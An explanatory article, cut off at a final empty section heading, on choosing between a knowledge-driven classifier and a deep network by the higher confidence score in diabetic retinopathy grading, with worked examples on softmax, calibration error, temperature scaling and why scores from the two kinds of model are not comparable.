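# Choosing the More Confident Model: Combining Knowledge-Based and Deep Learning Diagnosis, and How It Fails

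## Knowledge-driven models, deep networks and confidence scores

Some diagnostic software runs two models on every patient. A knowledge-driven classifier works from the findings clinicians use to define a disease, such as the number of small bleeds in a retina. A deep network, which is a neural network with many layers, learns to diagnose directly from raw data such as images. Each model gives its diagnosis a numerical confidence score. When the two diagnoses differ, one of the simplest ways to choose between them is the higher-confidence rule, which selects the diagnosis with the higher score.

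Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a natural place to try pairing a knowledge-based model with a deep network. Clinicians have written down which findings define each stage of the disease, and researchers can download tens of thousands of graded photographs. High blood sugar weakens the small vessels of the retina, which then leak, bleed or close. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (Biswas, Khan and colleagues, 2025) cites International Diabetes Federation figures showing that about 103 million people had the disease in 2021. Doctors cannot cure it, but early treatment can prevent or delay the loss of sight, so people with diabetes have their retinas photographed regularly, and a person or a computer program grades the photographs.

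### The five grades

Most clinics use the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale, which condenses the 14 levels of an older research scale into five, as *The Central Role of Oxidative Stress in Diabetic Retinopathy* recounts. The grades rest on a short list of lesions. Microaneurysms, tiny red bulges in the capillaries, come first. Haemorrhages are bleeds within the retina. Hard exudates are fatty deposits from leaking vessels, and cotton-wool spots are fluffy white patches where nerve fibres have lost their blood supply. In later disease the veins take on the outline of a string of beads, the small vessels inside the retina become abnormal, and finally fragile new vessels grow. Cleland (2023), in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, sets out the criteria:

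| Grade | Name | What the photograph shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No retinopathy | No abnormality |
| 1 | Mild | Microaneurysms only |
| 2 | Moderate | Haemorrhages, hard exudates or cotton-wool spots, but no sign of grade 3 |
| 3 | Severe | More than 20 haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina, or definite beading of the veins in at least two quarters, or prominent abnormal small vessels in at least one; no sign of grade 4 |
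| 4 | Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina |

Screening studies usually count grade 2 and above as "referable", so confusing grades 1 and 2 can determine whether a patient gets a specialist appointment.

### From findings to a grade

A knowledge-driven classifier starts with detectors that mark the lesions in the photograph. The software turns the marks into a list of counts, for example six microaneurysms, three haemorrhages, two hard exudates and no new vessels. Written rules can then convert these counts to a grade by working up the table from the bottom. In this example, there are no new vessels and no signs of severe disease, but there are lesions other than microaneurysms, so the grade is 2.

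Detectors rarely give such clear answers, so developers soften the rules. *XAI-MeD* (Urooj, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) gives each clinical statement a degree of satisfaction *s* instead of true or false, and scores each diagnosis by a weighted sum, *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …, with larger weights on more important statements. Where the conditions depend on one another, it replaces the fixed rule with a small classifier trained on the findings alone. An earlier paper from the same group, *Single Domain Generalization in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), compared five kinds of small classifier for KG-DG, a grader that combines clinical findings with a deep network. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the remaining errors, was the most accurate.

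IDx-DR, a system built on lesion detectors, has been in clinics for years. It has separate detectors for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates, and a further trained model combines their outputs to decide whether a patient has more than mild disease. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of IDx-DR that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The system caught 173 of the 198 analysed patients who had more than mild disease, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Most of its detectors are themselves neural networks, but it is still knowledge-driven because the final model receives only named clinical findings.

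### From pixels to a grade

A deep network goes directly from photograph to grade, without first listing findings. The network that Biswas and colleagues built passes a photograph of 672 by 672 pixels through layers of filters, and the last layer outputs five numbers, one for each grade. Earlier training on 1,000 kinds of everyday object had already shaped the filters. The researchers then trained the network on a public collection of 35,126 graded retinal photographs, adjusting the filters step by step so that the correct grade received a higher probability. Nobody gave the network a definition of a microaneurysm, so if it responds to microaneurysms, it does so because that helped it match the grades.

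### What each model tends to miss

The knowledge-driven classifier works from its detectors' output, including every mistake. Uddin, Farhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *HierarchiRetina* that a microaneurysm spans only 2 to 3 pixels in a 512 by 512 photograph. Even at twice that resolution, their detector found only about 40% of individual microaneurysms, and only about a quarter of its marks matched a real one. Because microaneurysms alone separate healthy (grade 0) from mild (grade 1), one false mark can turn grade 0 into grade 1, and one missed lesion can do the reverse.

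Knowledge-driven models can also miss findings that are not among their inputs. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *PARAGraph*, note that graders working only from detected lesions can overlook diffuse damage and changes in the vessels. Urooj and colleagues (2025) tested exudates, two kinds of haemorrhage and cotton-wool spots as inputs. These omit microaneurysms, which define grade 1, and new vessels, the main sign of grade 4, so a classifier with those inputs has to predict both grades from whatever tends to accompany them.

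Deep networks have trouble with the mild grade too. Biswas and colleagues' network misgraded 3,166 of 3,762 mild cases, mostly as healthy or moderate. Neighbouring grades share many lesions, and the advanced grades are rare in the training data. *Managing Diabetic Retinopathy with Deep Learning* (2026) also reports both difficulties. Only 708 of the 35,126 training photographs, about 2%, showed proliferative disease.

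A network can also pick up cues unrelated to disease. Biswas and colleagues drew heat maps of the pixels that most influenced each grade. Some of these pixels lay on a spot that repeatedly appeared in the same place in the photographs, probably dust or a smudge on the camera lens. The heat maps show that the spot had some influence on the output, but not that it caused any error. Giving a network the clinical findings does not necessarily help either. Uddin and colleagues fed lesion maps into their deep grader alongside the photograph. When they removed the maps or swapped in those of other patients, the grader's agreement with the human grades changed by at most 0.0003 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so it was grading from the photograph. The maps may have been too poor to be useful, or the photograph may already have contained the same information.

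Developers have a reason to keep the two kinds of model separate and combine their answers. They hope that missed microaneurysms and misleading smudges will cause errors on different patients. Suppose each model grades 80 of every 100 patients correctly. If their errors are independent, both fail on 4 patients, and a perfect chooser could get 96 right. If both fail on the same 20 patients, no chooser can get more than 80 right.

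Real pairs of models presumably fall somewhere between. Both models start from the same photograph, so a blurred image makes both less accurate, and the lesion detectors are often neural networks with weaknesses of their own. Zhang and colleagues provide modest evidence that the two kinds of information complement each other. Their grader merges a lesion branch with a whole-image branch and scored 88.6 out of 100 for agreement with human grades on one public dataset. The score fell slightly when either branch was removed, to 87.9 without the lesion branch and 86.8 without the whole-image branch. However, their grader merges two streams of evidence inside one network, which is easier than deciding which of two finished diagnoses to believe.

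### From class scores to a confidence score

The five numbers that leave a deep network's last layer are not yet probabilities. They can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax converts them. If *z*ₖ is the raw score for grade *k*, the probability for that grade is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the five values add up to 1. If the raw scores for grades 0 to 4 are 1, 2, 3, 0 and −1, their exponentials are 2.72, 7.39, 20.09, 1.00 and 0.37, which total 31.56. The probabilities are then 0.09, 0.23, 0.64, 0.03 and 0.01. The model diagnoses grade 2 because it has the highest probability, and that probability, 0.64, is usually taken as the model's confidence score.

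The formula does not guarantee that a diagnosis with a confidence score of 0.64 has a 64% chance of being right. Doubling all five raw scores, for example, raises the confidence score to 0.86 without changing the diagnosis or adding any information about the patient.

A confidence score can be read as the probability that an answer is correct only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the answers that a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are correct. An overconfident model's scores are higher than the actual frequency of correct answers. Checking calibration requires a group of patients, because a single patient either has the stated grade or does not.

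Expected calibration error is the standard way of doing this. It sorts patients into bins by confidence score, measures in each bin the gap between the mean confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of patients in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of patients in bin *b* and *N* is the total number of patients. In a hypothetical group of ten patients, four have scores of 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65, and the model is right about two of them. The other six have scores of 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95, and the model is right about four.

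| Confidence bin | Patients | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.23, or about 0.18. In both bins the confidence exceeds the accuracy, so this model is overconfident, and more so where its scores are highest. (Real evaluations use more bins and far more patients. With four people in a bin, one lucky guess moves the result a lot.)

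A model can have a low expected calibration error and still fail to detect disease. In the largest test by Biswas and colleagues, 74% of the 53,576 photographs showed no retinopathy. A program that labeled every photograph "no retinopathy" with a confidence of 0.74 would have an expected calibration error of almost zero, but it would miss every case of the disease.

The average can also hide a group of patients for whom the scores are badly off. Over that whole test, the real network was somewhat overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.89 and an accuracy of 0.83. On the mild cases alone, its confidence averaged about 0.83 but its accuracy was only 0.16, and its scores were higher when it was wrong (0.85 on average) than when it was right (0.68). Even a perfectly calibrated model could show some of this pattern, because calibration describes everyone who receives a given score, and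 a patient with one faint microaneurysm may get the same score as many healthy people who look much the same.

Calibration on one set of patients may not carry over to another. Domain shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to. A new hospital, a different camera or another population can cause it. When Biswas and colleagues tested the same network on 103 photographs from an eye clinic in India, its accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.50, while its mean confidence fell only from 0.89 to 0.74. The sample is small, but the 24-point gap between confidence and accuracy is hard to attribute to chance.

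### Two answers for one patient

A woman with a few microaneurysms and no other signs of retinopathy has grade 1 disease. The knowledge-driven classifier detects the microaneurysms and returns "mild" with a confidence score of 0.70, while the deep network returns "no retinopathy" at 0.93. She is a disputed case, meaning that the two models give her different diagnoses. The higher-confidence rule selects the deep network's diagnosis, so the software reports that her retina is healthy.

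She is invented, but the deep network's score is plausible. Biswas and colleagues' network had a median confidence of 0.93 on the mild cases it graded wrongly. The rule is safe only to the extent that, when the models disagree, the one with the higher score is more likely to be right.

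## How the higher-confidence rule works

The clearest published example of the higher-confidence rule is KG-DG, a diabetic retinopathy grader that Urooj and colleagues presented in September 2025. Each of its two models can grade a photograph independently, and the software reports the grade from the more confident model.

### The two graders inside KG-DG

The knowledge-driven side begins with YOLOv11, a general-purpose detector that draws boxes around objects in an image. Medical annotators marked lesions on about 500 retinal photographs, and specialists checked a random sample of the marks. The researchers used these photographs to tune the detector to find haemorrhages, hard exudates and cotton-wool spots. A second program traces the blood vessels and measures their width, twisting and branching angles. The researchers compared five small classifiers, and all five became less accurate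 when given the vessel measurements alongside the lesions, so the main version of KG-DG relies on lesions.

The software writes the findings as a list of numbers, such as the count of exudates and the density of haemorrhages. Gradient boosting then converts this list into a probability for each grade.

The deep network is a vision transformer, which divides a photograph into small patches and learns how to combine information across them. The researchers tried three designs, each with 20 to 22 million parameters and already trained to recognise everyday objects. They kept the earlier layers fixed and trained only the final part, which turns image features into grades. They trained the knowledge-driven classifier separately.

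Neither model is well equipped to detect mild disease. The knowledge-based model's lesion list leaves out microaneurysms, and the researchers shrank each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels for the network. At that size, a microaneurysm would be about one pixel wide, going by the lesion sizes that Uddin and colleagues give. Both models may therefore miss the same early cases.

### One comparison decides

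Let *y*_DL be the deep network's grade and *s*_DL its confidence score, and let *y*_KD and *s*_KD be the same for the knowledge-driven classifier. KG-DG reports

$$y_{\text{final}} = \begin{cases} y_{\text{KD}} & \text{if } s_{\text{KD}} > s_{\text{DL}} \\ y_{\text{DL}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a man's photograph shows three haemorrhages and two hard exudates, which makes his disease moderate (grade 2). The two models might give him these probabilities:

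| Grade | Deep network | Knowledge-driven classifier | Higher of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 1, mild | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 2, moderate | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 3, severe | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 4, proliferative | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The network's diagnosis is mild disease, with a confidence score of 0.46. The knowledge-driven classifier's diagnosis is moderate disease, with a score of 0.71. KG-DG uses the diagnosis with the higher score, so it reports moderate disease and the man gets his referral.

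If both scores had been 0.71, the second line of the formula would have applied, and the software would have reported the network's diagnosis, mild disease. Urooj and colleagues give no reason for favouring the network in a tie. Exact ties should be rare if the software keeps many decimal places, but they become more likely if it rounds the scores or if both models often give scores very close to 1.

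The formula affects the result only in disputed cases, because when the models agree, both branches lead to the same grade. In a disputed case, it uses only the highest probability from each model. The network gave moderate disease a probability of 0.19 in the man's case, but his result would have been the same if that number had been 0.40 or zero.

### Three variants, two of them equivalent

Urooj and colleagues also describe three other ways to combine the models. "Max confidence fusion" takes all ten probabilities, five from each model, and reports the grade with the highest one. "Class-wise max fusion" keeps the higher of the two models' probabilities for each grade, then reports the grade with the highest remaining probability.

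Both amount to the selection formula. The highest of the ten probabilities must also be the highest one from its own model, so it is that model's confidence score, and it must be at least as high as the other model's. Going grade by grade changes the order of the comparisons but not the winner:

$$\max_c \,\max\bigl(s_{\text{DL}}(c),\, s_{\text{KD}}(c)\bigr) = \max\Bigl(\max_c s_{\text{DL}}(c),\; \max_c s_{\text{KD}}(c)\Bigr)$$

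Here *s*(*c*) is the probability that a model gives to grade *c*. For the man in the table, all three methods give 0.71 and moderate disease. They can differ only in a tie, where the selection formula specifies the network and the other two leave the choice open.

This changes if the software rescales the scores separately for each grade before comparing them. Urooj and colleagues call the class-wise scores "normalized" but define no normalisation beyond softmax. Suppose the software divided each probability by the model's average probability for that grade, to make unusually high values stand out. If the network's average for mild is 0.10 and the knowledge-driven classifier's average for moderate is 0.25, the man's leading scores become 4.6 for mild and 2.8 for moderate. The class-wise method then reports mild disease, unless another grade's rescaled score is higher.

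Pattern recognition researchers call this way of combining classifiers the maximum rule. Josef Kittler and colleagues derived it from probability theory in the 1990s. The rule can also combine several outputs of one model. *Convolutional neural network classification of cancer cytopathology images* (2024) tests it on breast tissue images cut into blocks. The class with the highest probability in any block becomes the diagnosis for the whole image.

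Weighted fusion, the remaining variant in KG-DG, is a different method. It multiplies each model's probabilities by a fixed weight, adds them, and reports the grade with the highest total:

$$y_{\text{final}} = \arg\max_c \bigl(\alpha_{\text{DL}}\, s_{\text{DL}}(c) + \alpha_{\text{KD}}\, s_{\text{KD}}(c)\bigr)$$

With both weights set to one half, this is the average in the last column of the table, and the man's grade is again moderate. But if the network's weight rises above about 0.69, with the two weights still adding up to 1, his grade becomes mild. Urooj and colleagues tuned the weights by experiment.

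A weighted sum can also report a grade that neither model ranked first. Suppose that for another patient the network gives no retinopathy 0.50 and mild 0.44, while the knowledge-driven classifier gives moderate 0.52 and mild 0.42. Mild has the highest average, 0.43, and is arguably the sensible answer, since both models score it nearly as high as their first choice. The higher-confidence rule reports moderate because 0.52 is the highest single score.

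These distinctions affect how to read KG-DG's results tables, which have one row for "weighted" fusion and one for "non weighted" fusion. Urooj and colleagues do not specify which method produced the non-weighted row. If it was the selection formula or either maximum applied directly to the softmax scores, the results would be the same whichever of these was used, apart from ties. If it was a plain sum of the two models' probabilities, the row does not measure the higher-confidence rule.

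### Why the knowledge-driven classifier is supposed to take over

Urooj and colleagues intend the knowledge-driven classifier to take over when the network's confidence is low, and they expect this to be most useful on photographs unlike those in the training data. They argue that clinical definitions are stable. A cotton-wool spot is the same lesion at every hospital, even if the cameras differ, so a classifier that works from lesions should be less affected by a move to a new hospital.

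The detector that finds the spot is itself a neural network, tuned on a few hundred photographs. A new camera could make it miss lesions, just as it could cause errors in the deep network, even though the definition may be stable. In the group's own tests, the knowledge-driven classifier usually held up better on unfamiliar datasets, which supports their argument for this pair of models, but not for every pair.

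The rationale also assumes that the network is unsure when it is wrong. If it makes confident mistakes, its score stays high and the knowledge-driven classifier's answer is not used. Many researchers assume that confidence tracks accuracy. *Preliminary study of AI-assisted diagnosis using FDG-PET/CT for axillary lymph node metastasis*, which tested a network on scans of breast cancer patients, calls it "a generally valid assumption" that a network's high-confidence predictions tend to be more accurate than its low-confidence ones. That may well be true on average and still fail for the patients who matter most. For example, Biswas and colleagues' network was more confident on the mild cases it got wrong than on those it got right.

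Even where the assumption holds, it implies only that a network's answers at 0.90 are right more often than the same network's answers at 0.60. The higher-confidence rule compares the network's 0.90 with a score from a different kind of model, so the two models' scores must mean the same thing.

The formula also does not match its rationale, because it checks only whether the network's score is lower than the other model's, not whether the network is unsure. If the network scores 0.90 and the knowledge-driven classifier scores 0.91, the rule chooses the classifier, although a network with a score of 0.90 would not ordinarily be considered unsure. The rule can also choose an unsure network, as when the network scores 0.35 and the classifier 0.34.

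A fixed threshold would match the rationale better. *Deep learning assisted detection of glaucomatous optic neuropathy* describes such a system for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. A deep network makes the diagnosis unless its confidence is below 0.85, in which case a simpler classifier makes it using the cup-to-disc ratio, a standard clinical measurement of how hollowed out the head of the optic nerve has become. The simpler classifier's confidence does not affect which model is used.

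On one of the two sets of test images, the combined system was no more accurate overall than the network alone. On the other, it beat the original network but only matched a version that the researchers had tuned further. The researchers chose the 0.85 threshold because it gave the best results on those same test images, so the combined system would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

*Multi-center evaluation of radiomics and deep learning to stratify malignancy risk* combines a deep network with a classifier that uses numerical measurements of the image to assess the cancer risk of pancreatic cysts. If the classifier's score exceeds a threshold, the software discards the network's output. Otherwise, it takes a weighted sum of the two outputs.

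### Softmax does not calibrate the scores

Urooj and colleagues write that both of KG-DG's models produce "calibrated probabilities via softmax normalization", but softmax alone does not calibrate a model. Because the higher-confidence rule uses the diagnosis from the more confident model, poor calibration can change which diagnosis is chosen as well as the confidence score.

Multiplying a network's raw scores by a positive constant doesn't change the network's diagnosis, but it can change the one the software reports. If the network's raw scores for the man with moderate disease were three times as large, its confidence in mild disease would rise from 0.46 to 0.74. That exceeds the knowledge-driven classifier's 0.71, so KG-DG would report mild disease and he would lose his referral.

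Some developers include such a constant deliberately. *DDO* (2025), a medical consultation system that uses language models, estimates how likely a disease is from the model's raw scores for "true" and "false". It divides both scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. Lowering the temperature moves the two probabilities towards 0 and 1, and raising it moves them towards one half. The probabilities add up to 1 at every temperature, so adding up to 1 does not make them calibrated.

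Training pushes softmax scores towards the actual frequencies in the training data, because the usual penalty, cross-entropy, is severe for confident mistakes. But Urooj and colleagues trained KG-DG's network with a class-weighted version of this penalty. Such weights normally make errors on rare grades count for more, which helps the network detect those grades but also tends to raise their predicted probabilities above the rates at which they occur.

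Urooj and colleagues do not report measuring calibration, though it can be measured. They list accuracy, the F1 score (which combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms) and the area under the ROC curve. Accuracy and F1 depend only on which grade gets the highest score. The area under the curve depends on whether patients with a condition tend to get higher scores than patients without it, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. The researchers also measure how closely the lesion detector's boxes match the experts' and how much the datasets differ from one another.

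In the workshop version published in December 2025, Urooj and colleagues again use the word "calibrated" without giving a calibration measure. They also leave out the earlier version's discussion of limitations, where they had acknowledged that the combined system's performance depends on how it weights the confidence scores.

### How common the rule is

Clinical systems that apply this exact rule to a knowledge-driven classifier and a deep network seem to be rare. The other clear example, *NEURO-GUARD* (Urooj, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025), comes from the same laboratory. It uses a language model to consult clinical guidelines and write the code that looks for lesions, but it keeps KG-DG's selection formula. The formula compares the confidence of the two models, but the paper defines a confidence score only for the network. It also reports no calibration measure. *MedXAI* (Urooj, Banerjee and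 colleagues, 2025) replaced the formula with a system that routes cases through a tree of classifiers, and the group's later XAI-MeD also uses routing.

Blending the two models' scores appears to be more common than choosing the more confident model. *A review of deep learning-based information fusion techniques* (2024) lists voting, weighting and averaging as simple ways to merge the outputs of separate networks, and trained classifiers as a more elaborate option. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) uses a weighted sum. In one of its examples, a neural model gives a blood cell a 0.48 probability of being a basophil, a type of white blood cell, and the rules give it 0.95, so the sum supports that diagnosis more strongly than the neural model alone. *Dedicated Breast PET-Based Deep Learning Radiomics for Prediction of Pathologic Complete Response* uses a logistic regression trained on the two models'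 probabilities.

Other developers avoid comparing confidence scores. *Diagnosing attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) using artificial intelligence* describes a British system that gives an automatic answer only if its knowledge model and its machine learning model agree, and otherwise refers the patient to an expert. *MeDxAgent* (2026) gives a language model two lists of possible diagnoses, one of them from a knowledge base, and instructs it to weigh the clinical evidence instead of merging the lists or taking a vote. Miladinović, Biscontin and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI Framework for Explainable Retinal Disease Classification From OCT Images*, connect a neural network and expert rules in series. The network estimates the probability of each of ten signs in a retinal scan, and the rules turn those probabilities into a single diagnosis.

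The rule is also absent from the systems reviewed in *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026). The review covers 21 studies of clinical systems that combine a language model with explicit medical knowledge, and sorts them into four designs, none of which chooses the more confident side. In the design that gives the knowledge component the most power, that component can reject the language model's answer and make the model try again. The review excluded image graders like KG-DG, so it doesn't show how common the rule is among them. It does suggest that missing calibration checks are a wider problem, because they were among the most common reasons the reviewers rated all 21 studies at high risk of bias.

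Researchers also use the rule to choose between two deep networks. *PlncRNA-HDeep*, a program that identifies a class of RNA molecules in plants, does this in its "greedy" setting. Because there are only two possible answers, it measures confidence by how far a probability is from 0.5, so a probability of 0.10 beats one of 0.80.

The higher-confidence rule differs from a similar method that some researchers use when there are two possible answers, which is to take the higher of the two models' probabilities of disease. Suppose one model gives a patient a 0.10 probability of tuberculosis and another gives 0.60. Taking the higher probability leads to a diagnosis of tuberculosis. The higher-confidence rule leads to the opposite diagnosis, because the first model has 90% confidence that the disease is absent and the second has only 60% confidence that it is present.

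Results are mixed for the similar method of taking the highest predicted probability. Jansen van Vüren, Geldenhuys and colleagues (2026), in *How well do routinely collected demographic and clinical variables aid point-of-care lung*, combined a clinical-data model with a deep network for lung ultrasound, using data from 502 patients at a hospital in Benin. In preliminary experiments, taking the higher or the lower probability of tuberculosis consistently did worse than averaging or a trained combiner, though they give no figures. In *Ensemble learning for fetal ultrasound and maternal–fetal data*, which predicts whether a birth will end in a caesarean, taking the maximum worked better than taking the mean, but that comparison involved only image networks, before the researchers added the clinical data.

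## Why the two models' scores are not comparable, and what recalibration mends

The higher-confidence rule treats a score of 0.75 the same whichever model it comes from. But as in the case of the man with moderate disease, scaling up a network's raw scores (logits) can change which model's diagnosis the rule picks without changing either diagnosis. With three possible diagnoses, for example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first diagnosis a probability of 0.67, and doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises it to 0.87. If the knowledge-driven classifier gives a different diagnosis at 0.75, the rule picks the classifier's diagnosis before the doubling and the network's afterwards.

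Training determines the size of the logits, and it can go on enlarging them after the diagnoses have stopped changing.

### Why training inflates a network's scores

The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct diagnosis. If the first of three diagnoses is correct, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a penalty of 0.41. Doubling the logits lowers the penalty to 0.14, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.02. The penalty never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gaps between logits even when the network already ranks the correct diagnosis first.

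Mistakes have the opposite effect. If the second diagnosis is correct, the same first doubling raises the loss from 1.41 to 2.14. As long as the network misdiagnoses a fair number of training patients, these losses keep its scores from growing too high. But a large network can learn to diagnose almost every training patient correctly, which leaves very little to limit its scores. It still misdiagnoses some new patients, and it gives those wrong diagnoses the high scores it learned in training, when it was nearly always right.

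In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared old and new networks on photographs of 100 kinds of everyday object. A five-layer design from 1998 had an expected calibration error of 0.049. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its calibration error was 0.165, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Calibration error grew when the researchers increased either depth or width alone, and when they reduced weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the network's internal numbers small.

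They also tracked a 110-layer network during training. In the later stages, its error rate on unseen images fell from 29% to 27%, but its cross-entropy on those images got worse. The network was getting better at choosing an answer but worse at estimating the chance that the answer was right. The researchers say that network size and overconfidence are closely related, but that they cannot claim size is the cause.

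*No Free Efficiency* (2026) writes the confidence score in a form that makes the mechanism easier to see:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{-\Delta_j}}$$

Here Δⱼ is the margin between the winning logit and the logit for diagnosis *j*. Widening any margin raises the score, and in some networks the margins can keep growing after every training case is classified correctly. That alone does not prove that calibration gets worse, as the paper points out, because accuracy on new cases might also be rising. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* (Hedges, 2025) provides some evidence that the inflation is avoidable. Its training method tends to settle where the only remaining way to lower the penalty is to scale up confidence. On small images of everyday objects, with only a tenth of the usual labels, it matched the accuracy of ordinary training and produced less overconfidence.

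### Some medical networks are underconfident

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that other researchers have corroborated some of Guo and colleagues' findings. But medical networks do not all err in the same direction, because many developers use training methods that lower the scores. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct diagnosis with about 0.9, so training penalizes very high scores. Focal loss shrinks the penalty on patients for whom the network already gives the correct diagnosis a high probability, so training does little to push those scores higher.

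*A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* describes a network trained with both. It diagnosed about 94% of its test images correctly, but its average confidence was 0.65, and the highest probability it gave any diagnosis was 0.72. If another classifier gave a different diagnosis a probability of 0.75, the higher-confidence rule would always choose that diagnosis over the network's.

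Researchers can often tell whether a model's raw scores are too high or too low by fitting a temperature, the number that divides the logits before softmax. A best-fitting temperature above 1 usually means the scores were too high. The best-fitting temperatures were 1.28 to 1.48 for *DUET-Net*, which classifies brain tumours on MRI scans, and 1.48 for the screening network in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Transparent Parkinson's Disease Screening*. The temperature was 2.5 for the skin lesion classifier in *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026).

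Other networks were underconfident, so their scores had to be raised. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) fitted temperatures of 0.58 to 0.68 to brain tumour networks trained with label smoothing. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) fitted temperatures of 0.25 to 0.40 to networks that classify cervical cell images. Its best single network was right 99.7% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points. Most of that error must be underconfidence, because a network that is right 99.7% of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.3 percentage points on average. In *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*, a network that was 94% accurate was underconfident at almost every confidence level.

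So a developer cannot make the rule fair by taking a fixed amount off every deep network's score. Some networks need the opposite.

### Knowledge-driven scores have distortions of their own

A score based on clinical rules may not be a probability. The weighted sum that Urooj and colleagues use in XAI-MeD measures how well a patient's findings satisfy the conditions for a diagnosis. Comparing that sum with a softmax score requires converting it first, and the conversion method can determine which model is chosen.

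Suppose the weights for each retinopathy grade add up to 1, and a patient meets every condition for moderate disease and none for the other four grades. The five sums are then 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Dividing each sum by the total gives moderate disease a score of 1.00, which is higher than any network's score. Softmax gives it *e*/(*e* + 4), or 0.40. No patient could score higher than that with softmax, yet it is below even the network's low score of 0.46 for the man with moderate disease in the earlier example.

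MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections, used certainty factors that ran from −1 to 1. When two rules supported the same diagnosis with factors *a* and *b*, the program combined them as

$$c = a + b(1 - a)$$

Two rules with factors of 0.6 combine to give a score of 0.84, and a third rule with the same factor raises it to 0.94. That is reasonable if each rule draws on separate evidence. But if one rule counts haemorrhages, another measures their total area and a third checks whether any are large, the score still reaches 0.94, even though all three rules rely mostly on the same finding.

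A certainty factor also depends on how probable the disease was before the evidence. By its original definition, it is the fraction of the gap between that starting probability and certainty that the evidence closes. A factor of 0.6 therefore corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for a disease that 2% of patients have, and 0.80 for one that half of them have. It would be a mistake to treat the 0.6 itself as a probability and compare it with a network's softmax score.

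Naive Bayes produces probabilities, but it assumes that findings are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. Suppose moderate disease and no disease are equally likely at first, and haemorrhages, exudates and cotton-wool spots each make moderate disease four times as likely relative to no disease. Naive Bayes multiplies the three factors to get odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.98. If the three lesions always appeared together, the second and third would add no information, and the correct odds would be 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. Real lesions don't always occur together, but they do so often enough to push naive Bayes scores towards 0 and 1.

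Boosted trees, which KG-DG and XAI-MeD use, can produce underconfident or overconfident scores. Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found in 2005 that an older form of boosting gave underconfident scores, clustered away from 0 and 1. Modern gradient boosting usually starts every patient's scores near the overall frequency of each diagnosis, and each new tree moves them a little towards the training labels. With few trees, the scores stay too close to those frequencies, but with many, the classifier can fit the training patients almost perfectly, and minimising cross-entropy then inflates its scores much as it inflates a network's.

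### A missed lesion leaves no trace in the score

Uncertainty can also be lost when the findings come from a detector. A detector like the one in KG-DG scores each box it draws, and the software normally discards boxes below a cut-off. The knowledge-driven classifier then receives plain numbers, such as a count of haemorrhages. A count of zero looks the same whether the retina was clearly clean or the detector narrowly rejected a faint red spot.

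Suppose a photograph contains one faint spot, and spots like it turn out to be haemorrhages 40% of the time. The software discards the spot, so the classifier receives a count of zero and returns "no retinopathy" with a score of 0.95. With a count of one, it would have given "no retinopathy" a score of only 0.03. If the software had averaged over the two possibilities, the score would have been 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.03, or 0.58. Ignoring the detector's uncertainty raised the score to 0.95, high enough for this diagnosis to be chosen in most cases where the two models disagree.

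Training the classifier on the detector's counts, mistakes included, helps somewhat. If the detector often misses lesions, many training patients with a count of zero will have the disease, and the classifier will learn a lower score for a count of zero. But that score reflects the average photograph, so it is too high for a blurred one, where a miss is more likely, and too low for a sharp one. It also becomes wrong if a new camera makes the detector miss more lesions. Urooj and colleagues list dependence on auxiliary detectors among XAI-MeD's limitations, although their concern is mainly the cost of annotating lesions. Miladinović and colleagues' system for retinal scans keeps more of the information, because its rules receive a probability for each sign instead of a yes or no.

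### Class weights and synthetic patients

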